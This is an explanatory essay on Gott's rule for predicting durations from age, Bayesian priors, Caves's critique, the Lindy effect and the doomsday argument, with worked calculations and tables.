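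This is the urn problem with a town of every possible size in place of the two urns. In a town with n trams, the likelihood that the first one he sees is number 100 is 1/n if n is at least 100, and zero otherwise. Jeffreys could not use a prior that made every n equally probable, because n has no upper limit. With that prior, the posterior probabilities would be proportional to 1/n, and these values add up to infinity, so they could not be scaled to add up to 1.

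He chose a prior proportional to 1/n instead. This gives about the same weight to the range from 10 to 100 trams as to the range from 100 to 1,000, and so suits a traveller who doesn't know even roughly how big the town is. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

posterior probability of n trams ∝ 1/n × 1/n = 1/n², for n ≥ 100

and adding up these probabilities from any number N upwards gives

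P(at least N trams) ≈ 100/N

So the traveller should think there is about a 50% chance that the town has at least 200 trams, and a 10% chance that it has at least 1,000. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) contrasts this with the *maximum likelihood* estimate, the number of trams that would make the observation most probable, which is 100. That would mean the traveller happened to see the highest-numbered tram in town. Such an estimate can be too low but never too high.

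The tram reasoning applies to time if a thing's present age takes the place of the number on the tram, and its total duration takes the place of the number of trams. The chance that the total duration is at least (1+Y) times the present age is then 1/(1+Y), which is Gott's rule.

Gott also applies the tram problem to planets. If we number the planets on which humans are ever born, we were all born on number 1, so he puts the chance of a second at 50%. But Jeffreys gave the approximation behind this figure only for fairly large numbers. Summing the 1/n² terms exactly, starting from 1, gives 39%.

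The Bayesian version shows that the rule is justified only if the 1/n prior is. Gott argues that if all observers used the rule, 95% of them would be right, so the prior that leads to it must be correct. Monton and Kierland object that this is circular, since it will persuade only people who already accept his Copernican argument. They prefer a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which starts from the idea that someone who knows nothing about how long a process lasts should make the same numerical prediction whatever the unit of time. If you had misread the geyser's stopwatch, and it said ten years rather than ten minutes, you would change "minutes" to "years" in your forecast and keep the numbers the same. Jaynes showed that only the prior Jeffreys chose makes predictions independent of both the unit and the date on which the observer arrives.

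A harder objection arises if the man sees tram 100 in his home town. More people come from large towns than from small ones, so before he sees any tram he should already favour larger towns in proportion to n. This weighting exactly cancels the factor of 1/n in the likelihood, so seeing the tram only rules out towns with fewer than 100 trams and leaves his original prior otherwise unchanged. Critics including Caves think the same holds for durations.

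Gott accepts this reasoning for a man who knows how the sizes of towns are distributed. But if the man knows only the general shape of the distribution, and not how big a typical town is, he has to average over every possible typical size, again with a Jeffreys prior. The averaging removes the extra weight for large towns, so the prior for his home town is once more proportional to 1/n, and he gets the same answer as the foreign traveller. Gott explains that he uses this prior because he does not know a problem's natural scale, not because he thinks it has none.

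## When does predicting from age alone go wrong?

Gott's main evidence for his rule is its record with Broadway shows and world leaders. In 2000 the physicist Caves argued that the rule would have had much the same record even if a thing's age were no help in predicting its future. He was astonished that Gott would apply one formula to everything from plays to species, whatever else people knew about them. In 2008 he published a simpler version of his argument because he thought people citing the original had missed its point.

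### Why the rule passes its tests

Suppose a workshop is full of thirty-minute timers that people start at random moments throughout the day. You pick one that is ticking, without reading its dial. There is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its run and will go on for at least as long as it has already run, so Gott's rule is correct for this timer. The rule would also be correct if all the timers ran for an hour, or if the workshop held a mixture of kinds, because half of each kind would be in the first half of their run.

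Gott's rule goes wrong for an individual timer once you can read its dial. If the dial shows that 20 minutes have passed, the timer has exactly ten minutes left, but the rule still gives it a 50% chance of running for another 20. (In Caves's version, you are a prisoner, and poison gas will fill the room when the timer stops.) If the dial shows five minutes, the timer is certain to run for at least another five, but the rule again gives a 50% chance. The rule therefore overestimates the chance that a timer past the halfway mark will run for as long again, and underestimates it for the other timers. These errors cancel out when we count successes across the whole workshop.

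The errors cancel out for people too. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) imagines estimating someone's remaining life once a year by assuming they will live as long again as they already have. Half of these estimates will be too low and half too high, however long people live. For someone who dies at 80, the estimates are too low before age 40 and too high after it. Ignoring direction, the average error is 40 years. Ord calls such estimates well calibrated, because they err equally often in both directions, but inaccurate.

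Gott applied the rule to everyone alive in 1993. Using actuarial tables, he found that his 95% range should hold for 96% of them, which he took as a success. He also noted that the rule works best for middle-aged people and worse for the very young and the very old. We should expect this from a rule that works on average without fitting people of any particular age.

The counts of shows and leaders therefore mainly confirm that Gott chose his date without regard to how far along they were. To test whether age predicts the future as he says, one would have to sort the shows by age and check whether new and old shows each doubled their age about half the time.

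Caves's own method starts from whatever you believed about such things before you learned this one's age. Let S(t) be the fraction of them that you would expect to last at least until age t. If the thing has reached age t_p, you can rule out every shorter lifetime, but you have no reason to change the relative probabilities of the longer ones. The chance that it lasts at least Y times its present age longer is then

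S((1+Y) × t_p) / S(t_p)

For example, if you think that 40% of border walls last at least eight years and 10% last at least sixteen, an eight-year-old wall has one chance in four of doubling its age. This calculation doesn't use the Copernican principle. Gott knew when the Berlin Wall went up, and Caves thinks that this put him at a special time, eight years after its construction. Caves grants that Gott's reasoning in Berlin would have been impeccable if Gott had not known this date.

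### The missing factor of T

The Bayesian version of Gott's argument grew out of an objection by P. Buch, which *Nature* published in 1994. Buch multiplied a prior w(T) for the thing's total duration T by a likelihood of 1/T, as in the tram problem. This leads to Gott's rule only if the prior is also proportional to 1/T. Buch thought such a prior unreasonable because its probabilities add up to infinity. Gott accepted the derivation but defended the prior because the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Caves agrees that they do, but he thinks both men overlooked that things that last longer are more likely to be in progress when you arrive.

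For example, if 100 one-year shows and 100 ten-year shows open in a city every year, then 100 short shows and 1,000 long ones are running at any moment. If you come across a show that opened less than a year ago, there is a 50% chance that it is a short one, because all 100 short shows and 100 of the long ones are that new. Buch's method also starts at 50%, because the two kinds open equally often. But it then divides the probability of a long show by ten, since only a tenth of a long run falls in its first year, and gives a 91% probability that the show is short. This is too high because the method doesn't account for there being ten times as many long shows running as short ones.

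In general, the prior for things in progress is proportional to T × w(T). As with the tram in the home town, the extra factor of T cancels the likelihood, which leaves w(T) with lifetimes shorter than the present age ruled out. Caves reached the same answer without mentioning random moments.

Caves then found that, after this correction, a prior proportional to 1/T² produces Gott's rule. He shows that this is the only prior for which nothing changes if we stretch the past and the future by the same factor, so it suits someone who can't identify any time scale for the thing in question. In that situation, he considers Gott's rule the best available.

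Caves thinks we seldom know so little. People's loyalty to a government or a magazine changes over a generation or a lifetime. A new play may close because of bad first reviews or because its producer is tired of losing money, and a successful one must eventually replace its whole cast and cope with changes in taste. *Cats* had run for 6,263 days by the end of November 1999, so under the rule it had a one-in-five chance of running for another 68 years, but it closed in September 2000.

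### Twenty-four dogs

Caves used pet dogs, whose lifespans are roughly known, to test whether Gott believed his own predictions. In the autumn of 1999 he e-mailed his department twice to ask about pet dogs, and he put a notarised list of 24, with names, breeds and dates of birth, in his personnel file. Six were more than ten years old. For each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000, giving him odds of 2 to 1, that the dog would not live to twice its age.

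By Gott's rule, each dog had a 50% chance of doubling its age, so someone who trusted the rule would expect to win $3,000 from the six bets, with only an 11% chance of losing money overall. Gott refused, telling Physics World, "I don't do bets" (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, 2000). He also objected that the bet was biased, because his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the list, and he predicted that his 95% range would hold for about 95% of the 24 dogs. Caves replied that by refusing, Gott had conceded that the rule was not universal. When Caves contacted the owners in 2008, all six dogs had died before doubling their age.

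Gott later wrote that the oldest and youngest dogs in a sample are "special by definition". Four months after Caves made his list, all 24 dogs were alive and had outlived their lower limits. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any chance of outliving their upper limits, so Gott expected the range to hold for at least 22 of the 24.

This is probably right, for the same reason that the rule works in a workshop full of timers, but it doesn't justify a prediction about a dog whose age we know. Gott also writes that the rule should work for your own dog, and most owners know their dog's age. The rule gives a twelve-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24, though very few dogs live that long.

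Gott could tell that the six dogs were unusually old only because he knew how long dogs live. In 1969 he had no such way to tell whether eight years was old or young for a wall across a city. His rule is therefore best suited to cases where we don't know how long similar things usually last.

### Can ignorance justify the rule?

Monton and Kierland defend Gott by arguing that it is uncharitable to read him as offering a universal rule. Nobody who knows the timetable would predict when a lecture will end from how long it has been running, and Gott says that good data should override his formula. They admit that he sometimes forgets this, as when he invites readers to use the formula on their current relationship.

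They reply that Caves, in objecting to the missing factor of T, assumes that Gott's prior describes all the geysers that will ever erupt. If it does, he is right that long eruptions are over-represented among those we come across. But a visitor's prior might describe the geysers that are erupting now, and then it already includes the extra weight on long eruptions. If the visitor knows nothing about how long those eruptions will last, a prior of 1/T is reasonable and Gott's rule follows.

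This reply is mathematically sound, and Caves says something equivalent. A prior of 1/T² for all geysers, weighted by T, becomes a prior of 1/T for the geysers in progress. The dispute is about which set of geysers the visitor is supposed to be ignorant of, and the choice greatly changes the forecast. Suppose we apply the 1/T prior to all geysers instead, and assume that no eruption lasts longer than a million years. With Caves's correction, a geyser that has been erupting for ten years has a 94% chance of lasting at least another ten, compared with 50% under Gott's rule. Monton and Kierland accept that rationality doesn't require either choice, though they find theirs reasonable.

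They also point out that Caves's factor of T depends on the assumptions that things start at an even rate over time and that we could just as well have arrived before they began or after they ended. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks Gott's method is legitimate only if neither kind of arrival was possible. The Berlin Wall fails this condition, since Gott could have visited Berlin in 1955 and found no wall. The human race more plausibly meets it, because no human could have looked before the human race began or can look after it has ended.

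Gott's answer about the home-town tram was to average over every possible size of a typical town. That works for home towns because everyone has one, whatever size towns are. It applies less easily to walls and eruptions. If they were usually brief, a traveller arriving at random would usually find none, so finding one is already some evidence that they tend to last.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, also objects to Gott, arguing that the random-moment claim is empirical and needs evidence. He expects most biologists to say that "in the absence of data, you should go out and get some." Monton and Kierland reply that we can't easily get data for some things, and that Sober's view would leave us no more surprised to see an ancient geyser stop than one that started seconds ago. That implication does seem wrong, but our surprise supports only the weaker thesis that an older geyser probably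 has longer to go, not that its chance of doubling its age is exactly 50%.

Gott points out that when a Greek poet listed the Seven Wonders of the World, five were still standing, and that only the oldest, the pyramids of Egypt, still stand today. Monton and Kierland suspect that we find this example convincing because we guess at an explanation, such as very solid construction, that would also make the pyramids last in the future. Gott's official argument doesn't use any such guess.

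Monton and Kierland defend the weaker thesis more firmly than the exact formula. They call any change of forecast in which greater age means a longer expected future a "Gott-like shift". The longer a marriage has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue, although nobody should give a couple married for one minute a 50% chance of separating within the next minute. Adults show the opposite pattern, since their expected remaining life gets shorter as they age. Monton and Kierland also concede that the exact formula seldom applies in practice, because we can nearly always set some upper limit on how much longer something will last, even if that limit is the remaining lifetime of the Sun.

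### Falling, constant and rising hazards

We can state the condition under which the rule is exact without mentioning priors or random moments. It depends on how the hazard rate changes as the thing gets older. If we add up the hazard over the period from the present age to some later age and call the total H, the chance of surviving that period is

e^(−H)

Gott's rule is exact when the hazard is one divided by the age. This hazard adds up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, between any age and twice that age, so the chance of surviving to twice the current age is exactly one half.

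Suppose three things are eight years old and currently face the same hazard of 1/8 per year. They differ only in what happens to that hazard from now on.

| Hazard from now on | Chance of reaching 16 years | Chance of reaching 32 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as one divided by the age | 50% | 25% |
| Stays constant | 37% | 5% |
| Rises in proportion to the age | 22% | 0.06% |

The disagreement grows from modest at the first doubling to enormous by the second. This is one reason Caves wanted to judge the rule by the chances it gives to very long futures rather than by its very wide 95% ranges.

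When the hazard is constant, meaning that something is equally likely to end at any age, its age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. Caves gives the example of an atom in an excited state that lasts 20 minutes on average. If the atom has been excited for 15 minutes, Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of staying excited for another hour, but the true chance is 5%.

Caves also tried a constant hazard on the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years and a 20% chance of lasting another 492. With a constant hazard of one in 60 per year, roughly one closure per human lifetime, the chances are 13% and 0.03%. Caves admits that this may be too pessimistic, since a long record of success is surely some evidence of more to come. If the hazard instead falls in inverse proportion to the square root of age, the chances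 are 31% and 3%. He doesn't insist on any of these numbers, but they show how strongly a forecast depends on an assumption about the hazard, which is implicit in Gott's rule.

After childhood, a person's risk of dying rises with age. Caves imagines a fan at a baseball game who tells the 60-year-old in the next seat that he has a 50% chance of living to 120. Suppose the man's risk of dying this year is 1% and doubles every eight years, roughly as adult mortality does. His chance of reaching 120 is then about one in a billion.

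### The Lindy effect

Some kinds of thing are likely to last longer the longer they have already lasted. Writers on forecasting often call this pattern, which underlies Gott's rule, the *Lindy effect*. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot introduced "Lindy's Law" in 1982, taking the name from a 1964 article by Albert Goldman about how the regulars at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen, predicted comedians' careers. The essayist Nassim Taleb popularized the idea in *Antifragile* (2012) with the example of a book that has been in print for forty years and so is likely to stay in print for another forty. In *The Lindy effect* (2012), John D. Cook contrasts technologies, which he thinks follow this pattern, with people, who become more likely to die as they age, and atoms, whose chance of decaying stays constant.

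Unlike Gott's argument, the Lindy effect is, at least in its usual form, an empirical claim about particular kinds of thing. One can test it by collecting lifetimes and checking whether the hazard falls with age. According to Ord, researchers have confirmed the effect for some categories and not for others. It appears, for example, in many insects, frogs, rodents and grasses, which produce large numbers of offspring and lose most of them early. An individual that survives this stage has a longer expected future than a newborn, at least until old age raises its risk of death.

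Ord also found that writers use the name for two claims that cannot both be true. Mandelbrot and Taleb say that a thing's *average* remaining life equals its age. Under Gott's rule, its *median* remaining life equals its age, so it has a 50% chance of lasting at least that long again. If the average version holds at every age, the fraction of things surviving to age t falls as 1/t², and a forty-year-old book has only a 25% chance of lasting another forty years. If the median version holds at every age, the fraction falls as 1/t, and the average remaining life is infinite.

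Ord shows that the effect can occur without anything growing stronger, whereas Taleb explains it by supposing that some things grow stronger under stress and so age in reverse. In a collection of many kinds of radioactive atom, each kind has its own constant hazard. The unstable kinds decay early, so the atoms left after a long time are mostly stable ones. The hazard of the collection therefore falls with age, even though the remaining atoms haven't changed. Books may work in a similar way, if those few people want go out of print quickly.

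The same reasoning applies to a single object when we don't know how fragile it is. Suppose its hazard is constant but equally likely to be anything from zero to one per year. Each year the object survives is evidence against the high values. Once it is eight years old, its chance of reaching sixteen is 50%, which matches Gott's rule. Ord proves that for any such range of hazards starting at zero, the forecast approaches Gott's rule as the object gets older. Averaging over the possible hazards produces a distribution of lifetimes that approaches Caves's 1/T² prior, so we can arrive at that prior without assuming that the present is a random moment.

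This rescues the rule for things we know nothing about only if it is right to treat all hazards as equally likely, which raises the same problem as the cube factory. We could equally reasonably treat all average lifetimes up to a thousand years as equally likely instead. The average lifetime is one divided by the hazard, so this also describes ignorance of the same quantity. But under this assumption, the eight-year-old object now has a 97% chance of reaching sixteen.

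The effect holds more widely in its broad form, in which age merely lengthens the expected future. Ord shows that it can hold even for an object that is wearing out, provided that the hazard rises no faster than some power of the object's age and we are sufficiently unsure how large the hazard is. A very old machine may be more likely to last than a new one, even though it gets a little worse every year, because its age is evidence that it was well made. The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does in human old age. It also fades with time if we can be sure that the hazard never falls below some minimum. If something faces at least a 1% risk every year, its expected future cannot grow without limit.

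### How people predict durations

If the right forecast depends on the kind of thing, people should forecast differently for a film than for a pharaoh. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether they do. They asked two groups of undergraduates, of 208 and 142, questions such as how long a 39-year-old man would live, or how much a film that had taken $10 million so far would earn in total. Each student answered one question about each of five subjects.

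They compared the median answers with forecasts calculated from real data. Human lifespans cluster around an average, so the best forecast for a young or middle-aged man is close to that average, about 75 years. For an old man, it is slightly above his present age. Film earnings have no typical size, since most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. They calculated that the best forecast for a film's total earnings is about one and a half times its earnings so far. For how long a member of the US House of Representatives will serve in total, the best forecast is the time already served plus a fixed number of years.

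The students' answers followed all three patterns. They were indistinguishable from the calculated forecasts for lifespans, the running times and earnings of films, the lengths of poems and terms in the House. They did not fit the single 1/T prior that Gott recommends for cases of ignorance. Where the students lacked facts, they still seemed to know what sort of pattern to expect. They overestimated the reigns of pharaohs. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other people how long a pharaoh typically ruled, the median answer was 30 years, roughly double the true figure. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had to leave marriages out of the analysis because 52% of the students answered that the marriage would last forever.

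The word "optimal" in their title needs some caution, because their calculation multiplies the real distribution of lifetimes or earnings by the same likelihood of 1/T that Buch used. Whether this is right depends on how you heard of the film. If every film that passes $40 million is equally likely to come to your attention when it does so, Caves's method applies, and the same data imply a total of more than $100 million rather than $60 million. Mozer and colleagues (2008) raise a different doubt in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*. The close match is between the data and averages over many people, and they argue that individuals using simple rules of thumb could together produce those averages. Neither point changes the finding that people, as a group, do not use the same formula to predict lifespans and film earnings.

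Outside the laboratory, people can also revise their forecasts as an event unfolds. Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, studied 401 forecasts that 39 users of the forecasting site Metaculus made during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 about when it would peak in the US state of Virginia. Orr dates the wave's start to 29 November 2021, and it peaked on 13 January 2022.

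Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model is hard to apply when one person forecasts the same event repeatedly. Orr gives the example of a train passenger who says throughout the journey that it will take 50 minutes. Under the model, this answer implies after 41 minutes that the passenger started out believing such journeys typically take 50 minutes, but after 49 minutes it implies a starting belief of only 32. If the starting belief stays fixed, the forecast has to move later as the 50th minute approaches. The Metaculus users' forecasts fell between these two patterns. They differed substantially from the implied starting beliefs only when the predicted peak was less than five days away. Near the end, five of the six most active forecasters moved their predicted peak later.

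The forecasters as a group also seem to have responded to the number of cases. They moved their predicted peak earlier while cases were growing fastest and later when growth slowed. This was reasonable because a fast-spreading virus soon runs out of people to infect. A model that uses only the age of the wave can't take growth into account. On 10 January, three days before the peak, the wave was 42 days old, and Gott's rule would have given a median date of 21 February.

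Orr calls these findings provisional. They come from a single wave, and half the forecasters made three or fewer predictions each. But they fit Caves's advice about plays and magazines, which was to look at ticket sales and balance sheets before looking at the date of the first performance.

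## Does our position among all humans predict an early end?

Caves would judge a play's prospects by its ticket sales. For the human race, the equivalent evidence is what we know about asteroids, nuclear weapons, epidemics and other dangers. The *doomsday argument* adds evidence that people usually leave out, our place in the order of all human births. We are among the very first humans who will ever live if humanity spreads across the galaxy and lasts for millions of years, but our place is fairly ordinary if it dies out within a few centuries. According to the argument, we should therefore think an early end more likely than we did before considering our place.

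*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) compares learning our position among all humans to getting a blood test result. You would be surprised to find that your haemoglobin level was in the lowest 1% of the population, and by this analogy you should be just as surprised to be among the first 1% of all humans.

### Who published what

Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it. In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) recalls presenting it some forty years earlier at a meeting in Cambridge organised by the astrophysicist Martin Rees. His paper from about that time, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983), is about evolution, although writers often cite it as the source of the argument.

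Carter's first version of the argument was more alarming than his later ones. He assumed that the population had always doubled about once a generation, which would make the people alive today roughly as numerous as everyone who came before them. If a similar number of people were still to be born, humanity would last only a few more generations. Before publishing this, he checked United Nations estimates and found that the assumption was wrong. Population growth had been speeding up, with each doubling taking about half as long as the one before, so each involved a similar number of people, around 10 billion. There have been about ten doublings since our species emerged, which gives about 100 billion past lives, and Carter now expects roughly as many future ones.

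Carter (2011), in *Anthropic measure of hominid (and other) terrestrials*, prefers the term "finitude" to "doomsday", because a limited number of future people could live in a small population that declines slowly over a very long time. He thinks the argument counts against endless growth and against a large population that stays stable forever, but doesn't predict a catastrophe.

The philosopher John Leslie heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom credits Leslie with the first clear statement in print, which appeared in 1989 in the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen published his own version the same year in *Random Dynamics and Relations Between the Number of Fermion Generations*, a set of lectures on particle physics. Nielsen's version usually counts as independent, though Bostrom thinks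 Tipler may have influenced him too. Gott arrived at the idea separately and published it in 1993, in the same *Nature* paper as his rule.

### Treating oneself as a random human

A person's *birth rank* is their position in the order of all human births. The argument needs a reason to treat your birth rank like the number on a ball drawn from an urn. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, calls the premise that supplies this reason the *self-sampling assumption*. It tells observers to reason as though each of them were a random draw "from the set of all observers in their reference class". If the reference class is all humans, past, present and future, and N is their total number, it follows that

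P(your birth rank is k | N) = 1/N if k ≤ N, and 0 if k > N

Bostrom stresses that this is advice about how to assign probabilities, and that it does not require believing that people were randomly assigned to the century they live in. He supports it with a thought experiment. A hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, but no prisoner can see the outside of their own cell. It seems that each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. If they all bet on blue, ninety will win, however they came to be in their cells.

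The prisoners don't know which cell they are in, whereas we roughly know our birth rank. Bostrom therefore adds a case in which the prisoner finds out. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin falls heads, the machine creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100. Otherwise it stops. You wake up in one of the cells, knowing all this, and think heads and tails equally likely. You then step outside and see that your cell is number 1. You were certain to be there if the coin fell tails, but had a 1% chance of being there if it fell heads. The Bayes factor is 100 in favor of tails, so your probability for tails should rise from 50% to about 99%.

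In the doomsday argument, an early end corresponds to tails and a long future to heads. The reasoning about the machine depends on giving each outcome a 50% chance at the start. Some critics reject this starting point because they think your existence already favours heads, the outcome with more people.

Pretending that you once didn't know when you were born may seem odd. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* avoids this by calculating the probability that a person with all your characteristics, including your birth rank k, exists and is the one drawn. Such a person can exist only if N is at least k, and the chance of drawing that person from N people is 1/N, which gives the same formula.

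### 200 billion people or 200 trillion

According to the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. The figure is rough, since no population data exist for more than 99% of our species' history. The calculation starts with two people in 190,000 BCE and assumes steady growth between a few dates for which the population has been estimated. Nearly half of the births fall before 1 CE.

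Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses a present rate of 132 million births a year. At that rate, humanity would reach the smaller total in about 630 years and the larger one in about 1.5 million years. Suppose also that, after studying all the dangers, you give the smaller total a prior probability of 10%.

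Your birth rank of about 117 billion has a likelihood of 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,000 in favour of the small total, and the calculation runs as it did for the urns:

posterior odds = (1 to 9) × 1,000 = 1,000 to 9

The probability of the small total is now 1,000/1,009, or about 99%. Bostrom used a birth rank of 60 billion, but any rank up to 200 billion gives the same two likelihoods, and so the same probability.

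The argument multiplies the prior odds by 1,000 whatever they were, so the result varies enormously with the prior.

| Prior probability of 200 billion | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |

The physicist Ken Olum notes in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) that the small total becomes almost certain unless its prior was around one in a thousand or less. Someone who starts at one in a million can accept every step of the argument and still be 99.9% confident of the larger total. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* calls the factor of 1/N relatively modest and observes that strong priors withstand it. A prior of one in a million is strong enough, but few people who have thought about nuclear war would give the small total so low a probability.

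The argument doesn't determine which row of the table to use. That depends on how dangerous asteroids, weapons and diseases are. Shortly before his book *The End of the World* came out in 1996, Leslie wrote in *Times Higher Education* that he had put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, after considering nuclear and biological weapons, pollution and some more exotic threats. The doomsday argument helped move him to 40%. That change corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 13, which would be right if the long futures he had in mind contained about 13 times as many people as the short ones, rather than a thousand times as many.

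Leslie hoped the argument would make people more careful, and by this calculation caution would still be worthwhile. If a disarmament treaty cut the prior probability of the small total from 10% to 5%, the posterior probability of the large total would roughly double, from 0.9% to 1.9%.

He describes the argument as a preference for thinking our position fairly typical. This is a little misleading, because the likelihood 1/N is greatest when N is as small as possible, which would make you the last human ever born rather than someone in the middle of history. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) offers a better explanation, which is that Bayesian reasoning penalises hypotheses that allow many possible outcomes. The hypothesis that 200 trillion people will ever live spreads its probability over 200 trillion birth ranks, so it assigns very little to yours.

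### Gott's forecast from birth rank alone

Gott's version starts from the same random draw but ends in a forecast. He applies his rule to births instead of years. If 117 billion people have been born so far, then with 95% probability the number still to come is

117 billion / 39 < future births < 39 × 117 billion

or between 3 billion and about 4.6 trillion. At 132 million births a year, that gives humanity between 23 and about 35,000 years. The article in *Scientific American* uses narrower limits and gets a 50% chance that the last birth will come between 295 and 2,659 years from now. Gott also used the rule to estimate the chance that we will colonise the galaxy. He reasoned that colonisation would mean at least a billion times more people in the future than in the past, and so put its probability at about one in a billion.

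All the conversions into years assume a constant birth rate. If the population shrank until only a million people were born each year, another 117 billion births would last 117,000 years.

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) treats Leslie's argument and Gott's as members of one family. People often confuse the two, but they start from different information. Leslie starts with a prior based on evidence about real dangers and uses his argument to revise it. Gott needs only the birth rank. As with the trams, Bayes's theorem gives Gott's forecast if the prior is *scale-free*, meaning proportional to 1/N. With that prior, the chance that no more than 200 billion people will ever live is about 42%, regardless of the evidence about asteroids or viruses.

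A person with excellent evidence that humanity is safe can therefore accept Leslie's argument and still expect a long future, but has to reject Gott's forecast. Bostrom rejects it for a similar reason, since we do have evidence about humanity's prospects. Leslie's argument doesn't give a date by itself, so any claim that birth rank alone gives us a 95% chance of dying out within a given number of years depends on Gott's prior or something like it.

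### The chance of an end within one lifetime

Most of us care more about the next 80 years than about the next 35,000. Under the scale-free prior, the chance that at least n people will ever live is k/n, where k is the birth rank. The chance that fewer than x more people will be born is therefore

1 − k/(k + x) = x/(x + k)

At the present rate, just over 10 billion people will be born in the next 80 years. Taking x as 10 billion and k as 117 billion gives 10/127, or about 8%.

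Carter reaches a similar figure without the formula. He supposes that a third world war in the near future would involve about 10 billion people, out of the roughly 100 billion future lives he expects in all. Because they would be a small minority, he finds the message for our own lifetimes "relatively encouraging". An 8% chance of extinction may encourage someone who had feared worse, but it is still a high risk for such a severe outcome.

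Gott's original calculation, which used the age of our species in years, gives a very different answer. If humanity is 200,000 years old, the chance that it ends within the next 80 years is

80/(80 + 200,000) ≈ 0.04%

This is about 200 times smaller, although both calculations apply the same rule to the same species. The results differ because far more people have been born each year in recent centuries. Births averaged about 585,000 a year over 200,000 years, compared with 132 million now. Another 80 years would add 0.04% to humanity's age but about 9% to the number of people who have ever been born.

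### People, years or years of life

If we treat ourselves as a random draw at all, a draw from all humans seems much more natural than a draw from all dates in human history. Counting years would suit a visitor from another planet who, unlike us, arrived on a randomly chosen date, and so was no more likely to arrive in a crowded century than in a sparsely populated one. More than 200 times as many people are born in a year now as in an average year of the past, so a randomly chosen human is far more likely to come from our time than a randomly chosen date is. Carter's version accounts for this by making the probability of finding yourself alive at a given time proportional to the number of people alive then.

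Carter's principle gives more weight to people who live longer, instead of counting every birth equally. According to the Population Reference Bureau, life expectancy at birth probably averaged only about ten years for most of human history, so a large share of the 117 billion must have died as small children, too young to have wondered about their birth rank. Carter adds up the years people lived and estimates, to within a factor of about two, that past members of our species lived a total of about 2.5 trillion years. Over the next 80 years, eight billion people will live another 0.64 trillion. With these numbers, the formula gives a higher chance of an end within that time, about 20%.

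The 8% depends on the prior as well as on whom or what we are drawn from. Under a scale-free prior for births, every birth is a chance for humanity to end, so the yearly risk, now about 0.11%, rises with the birth rate. We could instead use a scale-free prior for years, which ignores the birth rate, and combine it with the self-sampling assumption. We would then treat ourselves as random people and give equal weight to every tenfold range of humanity's lifespan. If births continue at the present rate, this makes the chance of an end within 80 years about 1.6%.

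| You are a random | The prior is scale-free in | Chance of an end within 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| year of human life | total years of human life | about 20% |
| person | total births | 8% |
| person | humanity's lifespan in years | 1.6% |
| date in human history | humanity's lifespan in years | 0.04% |

The choice of prior, like the choice of unit for past events, should depend on causes, in this case on what could end the human race. A prior in years suits asteroid strikes. Engineered diseases and new weapons are more likely when there are more people to invent them, which is a reason to use a prior in births, though technology matters at least as much as population size. Anyone who knows enough about the causes to choose between these priors also knows enough to estimate the dangers directly, as Leslie did, and to apply the doomsday argument to that estimate instead.

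## How do critics answer the doomsday argument?

Most people who hear the doomsday argument think it must be wrong, but they disagree about why. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, reports meeting more than a hundred objections, many of them inconsistent with one another. Some are easily answered, such as the objection that a Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been badly wrong about how many people were still to come. If every human who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them will be right, so the method can be good even if it misleads a few people in unusual positions.

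The more serious critics dispute a particular step in the calculation. In the standard example, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. After studying the dangers, we give the smaller total a prior probability of 10%, and taking our birth rank into account then raises it to 99%.

### Does your existence favour a larger population?

The most common objection, according to *The Noonday Argument*, is that this calculation leaves out the fact that you exist. If 200 trillion people are going to live, there are a thousand times as many chances for you to be one of them as there are if the total is 200 billion. So before you consider your birth rank, you should weight each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains. Bostrom named this principle the *self-indication assumption*. The philosopher Dennis Dieks first used the idea against the doomsday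 argument in 1992, and Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, showed that the two effects cancel exactly:

prior odds on the smaller total = 1 to 9

after weighting by the number of people = (1 to 9) × 1/1,000 = 1 to 9,000

after considering birth rank = (1 to 9,000) × 1,000 = 1 to 9

The probability of the smaller total returns to 10%. The same thing happens with any prior and any two totals at least as large as your birth rank. Caves made a similar correction to Gott's rule by pointing out that a long-running show is more likely to be in progress when you arrive.

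Kopf and colleagues compare the two hypotheses to two roads, one with many more houses than the other. Suppose one road has 10 houses and the other has 1,000. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010, it is almost certainly on the road with 1,000. If you then learn that it is the seventh house from the north end, the two roads become equally likely, because each has exactly one seventh house.

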